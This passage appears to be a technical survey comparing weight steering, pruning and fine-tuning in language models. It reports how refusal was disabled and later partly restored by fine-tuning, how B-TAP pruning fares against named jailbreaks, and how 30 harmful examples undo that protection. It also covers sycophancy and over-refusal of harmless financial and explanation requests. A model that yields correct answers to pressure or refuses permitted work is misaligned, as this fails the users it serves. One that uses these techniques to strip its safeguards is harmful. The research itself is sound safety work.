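A developer who writes steering into a model's weights may later fine-tune the model, or release it for others to fine-tune. Glass and colleagues tested the effect of this later fine-tuning on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They made two separate edits to each model, one that removed or weakened the refusal direction and one that amplified a direction for short answers. They then trained some copies of the edited models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that a model of human preferences scores highly.

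| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Average length of short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 tokens |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 tokens |
| After the edit and supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 tokens |
| After the edit and RLHF | 7% | 59.4 tokens |

They measure how much of the effect survives as

(original − fine-tuned) / (original − edited)

which is 1 if the behaviour stays as the edit left it and 0 if it returns to where it started. For refusal, the average was 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.98 after RLHF. The results varied widely between models, from −0.04 in SOLAR-10.7B to 0.56 in Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning. Short answers survived completely in the three Llama models but mostly or entirely disappeared in the other two.

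Only about 0.1% of the supervised training examples were refusals, yet they were enough to bring back much of the behaviour. Supervised training and RLHF used different data and settings, so the gap between them does not show that RLHF generally undoes less of an edit. The RLHF run may have provided less training signal against this particular edit.

The loss looks somewhat smaller when the edited models are compared with unedited models given the same supervised fine-tuning. The unedited models refused 94% of harmful requests after this training, so the edit still lowered refusals by 33 points. In SOLAR, the training raised refusals from 60% to 79% without the edit, while the edited version ended at 62%. SOLAR therefore kept none of the effect by the measure above, even though the edit still lowered refusals by 17 points in this comparison.

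Fine-tuning did not produce this result by restoring the old weights. Across all 20 runs, it reversed at most 0.79% of the edit. It did change how strongly the matrices wrote along the steering direction r, by 2.9 times as much as along a random direction. But the new pattern of input weights was almost at right angles to the one the edit had altered. Suppose a matrix originally wrote along r with input weights (3, 0), and the edit set them to (0, 0). Fine-tuning that changes them to (0, 1) makes the matrix write along r again, but in response to a different part of the input.

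How much of the behaviour returned was also not significantly related to how much of the edit was reversed by training (r = 0.23). The models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore cannot replace testing the model again. Steering while the model runs avoids part of the problem, because the developer can compute a new vector after each round of training.

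These experiments used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Glass and colleagues expect LoRA to leave the edit intact too, but did not test this. They also did not train a model to give short answers and then fine-tune it again, so it is unknown whether behaviour added by steering fades faster than behaviour learned through training.

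## Steering compared with pruning

Pruning is the simplest edit to a model's weights, because it only sets some of them to zero. Researchers have used it against many of the same problems as steering, including harmful answers, sycophancy and social bias. Pruning a whole neuron is a special case of steering.

### Pruning a neuron is steering with a fixed setting

AUSteer decomposes a feed-forward block's output into a sum of the columns of its matrix W, with each column W₍:,ᵢ₎ weighted by the neuron activation xᵢ. Multiplying xᵢ by m changes the output by (m − 1)xᵢW₍:,ᵢ₎. Setting m to 0 removes the term from the sum, exactly as deleting column i would. Pruning a neuron is therefore the same as steering it with a multiplier of zero for every token of every input.

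For example, suppose W has the columns (1, 0) and (2, 3), and x = (4, 1), so the output Wx is (6, 3). Setting the second activation to zero changes the output to (4, 0), and so does replacing the second column of W with zeros.

Constant steering adds the same vector to the output on every input, whereas pruning neuron i adds −xᵢW₍:,ᵢ₎, a fixed direction scaled by the neuron's activation xᵢ. Pruning therefore changes nothing on inputs where the neuron is inactive, but it does change the output when the neuron is active for reasons unrelated to the target behaviour.

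Pruning a single weight can remove a neuron's effect on one output while keeping its effect on another, which scaling the neuron's activation cannot do. In the example, setting only the 3 to zero removes the second neuron's effect on the second output and gives (6, 0). Multiplying that neuron's activation by m gives (4 + 2m, 3m), which does not equal (6, 0) for any m.

Steering can amplify or reverse a behaviour, introduce activity that was absent, or change the behaviour's strength from one request to the next. Pruning can only remove or keep each weight, so the main way to make its effect stronger or weaker is to prune more or fewer weights.

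### How B-TAP chooses which weights to remove

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced behaviour-targeted attribution and pruning (B-TAP) in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They wanted to find the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once a jailbreak has got past its refusal training.

B-TAP starts from examples of the behaviour. The researchers disabled refusal in each model, gave it 412 harmful requests and kept the answers. For every weight w in the attention and feed-forward matrices, they then computed a signed score:

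I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

L is −log p(answer | request), averaged over the examples, so it is low when the model gives the harmful answers high probability. Setting a weight w to zero changes L by about −w times the gradient, which is −I(w). If w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score I(w) is −0.1. Removing the weight should then raise L by about 0.1 and make the harmful answers less likely, so the weight is a candidate for pruning. If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answers more likely.

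A weight that supports harmful answers may also matter for ordinary ones. B-TAP therefore computes the same product on 412 ordinary instructions and their answers, but ignores the sign, because a large effect in either direction is a reason to keep the weight. These important weights form the preservation set. B-TAP then prunes the set difference:

pruned weights = (top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for ordinary answers)

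Suppose weights A, B, C and D contribute most to harmful answers, and B and D are also among the most important for following ordinary instructions. B-TAP then sets only A and C to zero.

Orgad and colleagues chose p and q using 100 further harmful requests. Where possible, they chose the setting with the highest TriviaQA accuracy among those that brought harmfulness below 0.1. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier that scores an answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and useful it is.

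The score is only an approximation because it is calculated for each weight separately. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may change little, so both can get low scores even though removing both would have a large effect. Testing the model after pruning shows the actual effect on its behavior.

### How much harmful output B-TAP removes

B-TAP set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion. The table shows average harmfulness before and after pruning for four kinds of attack.

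| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM jailbreak, averaged over ten languages | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Suffix optimised to break the model | 0.281 → 0.002 | Failed on the unpruned model | Failed on the unpruned model |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

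Most of the reductions are large, but Llama remained vulnerable to long prompts filled with invented examples of compliance. With 16 such examples, the pruned model was slightly more harmful than the original (0.245 against 0.218).

The hardest test disabled refusal and gave the model the opening of a compliant answer to continue. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Many of the pruned models' answers were repetitive or incoherent. These results suggest that pruning did more than increase refusal, because a model that only refused more often would have become harmful again once refusal was disabled.

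Pruning to reduce one kind of harm also reduced others. For instance, pruning weights chosen from requests for malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues first removed overlapping requests from the data, so this result suggests that different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights.

Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Removing the same number of random weights, matched for size and for position in the network, had almost no effect on harmfulness or ordinary performance. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmfulness less than removing the top ones, and the gap was larger for stronger attacks.

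B-TAP could not isolate factual knowledge in the same way. When it targeted the weights behind correct TriviaQA answers, factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers declined together. Only some behaviours, therefore, depend on a set of weights that can be pruned with little effect on other abilities.

How much harmfulness pruning can remove also seems to depend on how developers trained the model. Orgad and colleagues tested successive training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B with refusal disabled, and allowed a loss of up to 10 points on TriviaQA. Pruning could remove at most 38.5% of the harmfulness after supervised fine-tuning, and 94.1% after preference training, in which a model learns to favour better responses over worse ones. This suggests that preference training matters, but the later checkpoint had also had more training overall. Model size mattered too. The smallest Qwen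 model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, had no separable set of weights.

### What the pruned models lose

The pruned models scored close to the originals on most standard benchmarks. Llama's TriviaQA accuracy, for example, fell from 68% to 64%. Instruction following declined most, largely because the pruned models had become more cautious.

The caution is much clearer on harmless requests close to subjects that models often refuse. Llama refused 2.3% of harmless questions about financial advice before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but the 14-billion-parameter version now apologised first in 73% of cases.

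The pruned models also refused to explain why a request was harmful. Qwen2.5-14B refused 1% of the time before pruning and 99% afterwards. When the researchers supplied the first few words of the explanation, the model could still produce one, although the average quality fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 5. The knowledge was mostly intact, but a content moderator who didn't supply those words would almost always get a refusal.

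An ungated refusal vector causes the same side effects for a similar reason. In both cases the change applies to every request, and harmless requests near the target use some of the same model components. The preservation set came from general instructions with safety-related prompts filtered out, so it did little to make B-TAP preserve answers about sensitive subjects. An obvious next experiment is to add harmless financial and safety questions to that set.

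The location of the weights also affects what steering could achieve. Pruning five to seven consecutive layers was enough for the full effect on refusal. For harmful answers, pruning any one quarter of the network was not enough, and in the two Qwen models neither was pruning the most effective half. A vector at one layer can plausibly control whether a model refuses, but these results give reason to doubt that such a vector could remove the model's ability to write the harmful answer.

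### Pruning before harmful fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues also used B-TAP against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice, then used its answers to 1,000 further prompts to score the weights. They then pruned the original model and fine-tuned it on the same data.

The pruned models learned the narrow behaviour as well as unpruned ones, but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Random pruning did not reduce these answers, and pruning against harmful answers reduced them only sometimes, and by less. Pruning weights chosen from one subject often helped after fine-tuning on another.

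This pruning resembles steering with a persona vector during training, since both methods change the model before it can learn the unwanted trait. Pruning sometimes harmed other abilities; for example, removing the weights identified from the extreme-sports data made Qwen2.5-14B noticeably worse at coding.

### A direct comparison on sycophancy

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compares B-TAP with steering and prompting on the same models and questions. It studies factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user doubts it or suggests a wrong one. Its version of B-TAP removes 1,000 weights, about one in ten million.

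The table shows how often the models gave in on questions not used to choose the weights. One prompt instructs the model to reflect and the other to be assertive.

| Model and kind of pressure | Original | Pruning | Steering | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, familiar wording | 57.4% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pushback after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 83.2% | 25.1% | 46.7% |
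| Llama-3.1-8B, an argument for the wrong answer | 89.7% | 55.4% | 85.3% | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, familiar wording | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pushback after the answer | 38.1% | 14.8% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, an argument for the wrong answer | 72.1% | 45.5% | 66.4% | 70.1% | 75.0% |

Pruning reduced sycophancy far more than steering did in all six rows. Random pruning changed these rates by half a point at most. In Llama, however, the reflective prompt, which needed no access to the weights, did better than pruning unless the user gave an argument.

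Steering lowered the rate by only one to six points here, so the result is better evidence against this particular vector than against steering in general. The vector was not useless, because in Llama steering came much closer to matching pruning when the user merely expressed a wish for a certain answer. In that case, steering lowered the rate from 57.7% to 40.5%, and pruning lowered it to 38.7%.

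Giving in less often is an improvement only if the model still accepts good corrections. Shapira and colleagues therefore measured how much a claim changed the log-odds of the claimed answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. In Llama, pruning weakened useful corrections more than it weakened sycophancy. It reduced the effect of a correct claim from a reliable source by 53%, from 6.14 to 2.86, and the effect of a user's false claim by 35%, from 5.59 to 3.63. In Qwen, it reduced the effect of false claims more, by 42% compared with 25% for correct ones.

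The prompts and steering had the same problem, as the drop in agreement with users correlated closely with the drop in agreement with reliable sources (r = 0.90 in the two open models). The two behaviours also share some weights. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 chosen weights matched the original selection, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection on new samples.

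After pruning, the models were less likely to change an answer when someone gave them a good reason. Standard tests would miss this, because the models did about as well as before on general benchmarks and could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

### Pruning for bias works best where it was fitted

Harmful answers to different kinds of request seem to rely on shared weights, but racial bias appears to depend more on the situation. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer a seller for a product, and changed only the name. They used 64 names that people strongly associate with either Black or white Americans, and ran every prompt 100 times.

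Their measure is the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (average for Black names − average for white names) / pooled standard deviation

If the model suggests $90 on average for Black names and $100 for white names, with a standard deviation of $20, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is −0.5. An SMD of zero means the two averages are equal.

To find the neurons to prune, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its outgoing weights. They selected the neurons that ranked highly for Black names but not for white ones, which is another use of a set difference, and set their activations to zero. They also pruned the attention heads that paid the most attention to the names. The table gives the average SMD on ten purchase prompts.

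| Source of the pruned units | Neurons | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same purchase prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other purchase prompts | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning nearly eliminated the average gap when the researchers used the same prompt to choose the neurons and to test the model. Pruning neurons chosen from other scenarios removed only about 37% of the gap, and pruning attention heads chosen from other scenarios removed almost none. Only about 12% to 16% of the neurons chosen for another scenario were also chosen for a given purchase prompt.

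The decline may make the bias look more specific than it is. For the broader tests, Ma and colleagues pruned only the neurons that appeared in the list for every source prompt. This meant pruning fewer neurons, which could account for some of the remaining bias. A fair test would prune the same number each time, or choose the number that gives the best result on separate prompts.

The check on ordinary performance was also narrow. At least 98% of answers remained numbers within the range the original model had produced, which rules out absurd prices but does not measure reasoning, knowledge or other kinds of bias.

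### Steering for bias, and why the numbers do not compare

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) tested steering against three alternatives in Mistral 7B Instruct. They built one vector for each of eight kinds of bias, such as age or nationality, from 300 contrastive pairs. The pairs came from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes. A typical question describes a meeting between a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old and asks which of them forgot about it. The correct answer is that the description doesn't give enough information to tell.

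The alternatives were an instruction to be fair, a LoRA trained on the same BBQ data, and a version of Self-Debias in which the model writes several answers and then checks each one for bias. The table averages the published scores for each test, and higher is better throughout. CLEAR-Bias uses jailbreak wording to draw out stereotypes, and StereoSet compares the probabilities the model assigns to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

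| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| Prompt | 61.1 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | 70.1 | Not applicable | 41.0 |
| LoRA | 58.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 46.8 |

Steering did best on seven of the eight kinds of bias in BBQ, and its gains carried over to CLEAR-Bias. It helped little on StereoSet, where LoRA was clearly better. Steering also lowered the MMLU score the least, by 3.9 points.

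The alternatives look weaker than they should. LoRA reduced MMLU accuracy to about chance, so this training run had damaged the model, and a more careful one might have done better. The one-sentence prompt lowered accuracy by 16 points, and lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The model may have declined to choose an answer more often, or changed its answer format.

A single accuracy score for BBQ can hide a similar problem. Half of its questions lack the information needed to answer them. A vector that makes the model say "can't answer" more often would raise accuracy on those questions and lower it on the rest. Separate scores for the two halves would show whether steering reduced reliance on stereotypes or only made the model more cautious.

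The 12.8-point gain on BBQ and the 37% reduction in Ma and colleagues' price gap are not comparable, because the studies used different models and defined bias differently. Siddique and colleagues counted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, while Ma and colleagues measured a gap between groups in numerical advice. Siddique and colleagues also tested transfer to new datasets about the same kinds of bias, while Ma and colleagues tested it on different decisions. A vector built from BBQ might not affect the prices a model suggests, and pruning neurons chosen to equalise prices might not improve results on BBQ.

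### Adjusting neurons and pruning them to remove a skill

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), a separate team from the developers of inference-time intervention, made another direct comparison in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*. They tried to make models lose either mathematics or Python coding while keeping the other, and compared their methods with Selective Pruning, which removes neurons that matter more for the skill to forget than for the skill to keep.

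Their Neuron Adjust method changes a neuron's value while the model runs, so it is a form of gated steering. It first records each neuron's mean and standard deviation on the two skills, just before the activation function. During generation, it checks whether the current value v is more likely to belong to the forgotten skill (f) or the retained one (r). If the forgotten skill is more likely, it usually replaces v with

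v′ = μᵣ − σᵣ(v − μ_f)/σ_f

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on coding, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on mathematics. A value of 6 is one standard deviation above the coding mean. To remove coding, the method replaces it with 0, which is one standard deviation below the mathematics mean. This disturbs the coding signal more than replacing it with 2, one standard deviation above the mathematics mean, would. The method leaves values typical of mathematics unchanged.

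Selective Pruning could remove mathematics and leave coding largely intact. It failed to remove coding while preserving mathematics, and the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their neurons. Neuron Adjust did better at this, with little effect on MMLU. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding share neurons, so deleting a shared neuron harms both skills, while adjusting it only when its activation looks like coding spares mathematics.

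Such a sudden collapse could also mean that pruning removed a few neurons the model needs for all text. Contrastive neuron attribution excludes neurons that are active on nearly every prompt, and B-TAP's preservation set has a similar purpose. A pruning method with that protection might have done better than Selective Pruning. The results also somewhat overstate every method's performance, because the researchers ran each experiment three times and reported the best run.

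Neuron Adjust had trouble with overlapping skills too. When it removed German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic from Llama-3-8B, the model also became much worse at one or more of the other languages.

The team's strongest method, Key Space Detection, records the range of values typical of the unwanted skill for each feed-forward neuron in the last layer. If all the neurons' values fall within their ranges, it stops generation and returns "Your query is not valid." For most tasks, performance on the unwanted skill fell by more than 80% and performance on other skills by less than 10%. The method does not alter the skill itself, so anyone who removes the check gets the full skill back.

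None of these studies compares steering, pruning and fine-tuning on the same model and task. Shapira and colleagues did not include fine-tuning, Siddique and colleagues did not include pruning, and Li and colleagues rated fine-tuning in a table of general properties without running it. Combining their results would not replace a direct comparison, since each study had at least one weak baseline. A useful test would involve tuning all three methods to the same target effect, then measuring refusals of harmless requests, responses to good corrections and performance under jailbreaks.

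### Damage that perplexity ranks wrongly

Pruning can also make a model systematically wrong in ways that general measures do not reveal. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied this in the smallest version of GPT-2 in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. The model had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, by supplying the recipient's name. For example, if Mary and John are out shopping and John hands over a drink, the missing name is "Mary". Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads that work together on this task, including "name movers", which copy the correct name to the output.

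They pruned 30%, 50% or 70% of the neurons or attention heads, choosing either those with the smallest weights or a random set.

| What they pruned | Correct name preferred | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| 30% of neurons, smallest weights | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| 50% of heads, smallest weights | 45.7% | 41.2 |
| 70% of neurons, smallest weights | 42.2% | 18,934 |

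Guessing between the two names would give about 50% accuracy. The model with 30% of its neurons removed did much worse because pruning had shifted its outputs toward the wrong name. All 26 heads were still present, but the name movers' total contribution to the correct answer had fallen from +3.58 to −1.10. One name mover now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. Pruning more neurons brought accuracy back towards chance, as the signals for both names weakened.

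This model had lower perplexity than the one that had lost random heads, although it did worse on the task. Its perplexity would still have indicated damage, since it had risen more than sixfold. The cause of the reversal is unclear. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute it to the loss of the largest neurons, but the procedure they describe removes the smallest.

This pruning was for compression and removed a far larger share of the network than B-TAP does, so it provides little evidence about how often targeted pruning reverses a behaviour. But it does show that a component's presence after pruning doesn't establish that it still works as before, which matters to anyone who wants to prune a model without changing its safety behaviour.

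### Reversing, adjusting and defeating the change

Pruning erases the old values, as does removing a direction from a matrix, so undoing it requires a saved copy of them. For 80,000 weights, that copy is 480 kB (two bytes for each value and four for its position), about as much as a steering vector and gate at every layer. An operator could therefore restore a pruned model quickly, but switching between the pruned and original versions for each request, as one can with a steering vector, would be awkward when one server handles many requests together.

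Steering is also easier to adjust than pruning, because an operator can change a steering vector's strength by changing one number. To make pruning milder, the operator has to choose a smaller set of weights to remove and test the model again, and removing half as many weights may not halve the effect.

A pruned model needs no extra computation to run, but it usually runs no faster, because ordinary hardware still multiplies by the scattered zeros. Neuron Adjust adds computation because it checks every selected neuron at every token. Preparing this method for Llama-3-8B took less than 15 minutes on a single older GPU. B-TAP needs gradients for every candidate weight, so it requires more memory than averaging activations, though far less computation than a long training run.

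Pruning has a clearer advantage when a developer releases the weights. A steering vector applied while the model runs is separate from the weights, so anyone running the model can leave it out. Pruned weights are zero in the released copy, so a user without the original has to train the removed ability back in.

Undoing the pruning may take little effort. Orgad and colleagues largely, but not completely, restored the pruned models' ability to write harmful text by fine-tuning them on 30 harmful requests and answers. A judge model rated from 1 to 10 how useful the answers would be to a malicious user. Unpruned models given the same fine-tuning had a median of 9, while more of the pruned models' answers scored between 1 and 4. For example, when asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the unpruned Llama described a full set of features, while the pruned one gave a name and a single sentence.

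Fine-tuning on harmless data was less effective at undoing the pruning, but its effect varied with the model. Pruned models were still less harmful than unpruned models given the same training, by 88% for Llama-3.1-8B, 59% for Qwen2.5-14B and 32% for Qwen2.5-32B. Ordinary further training can therefore remove much of the protection from a pruned model, even if no one attacks it.
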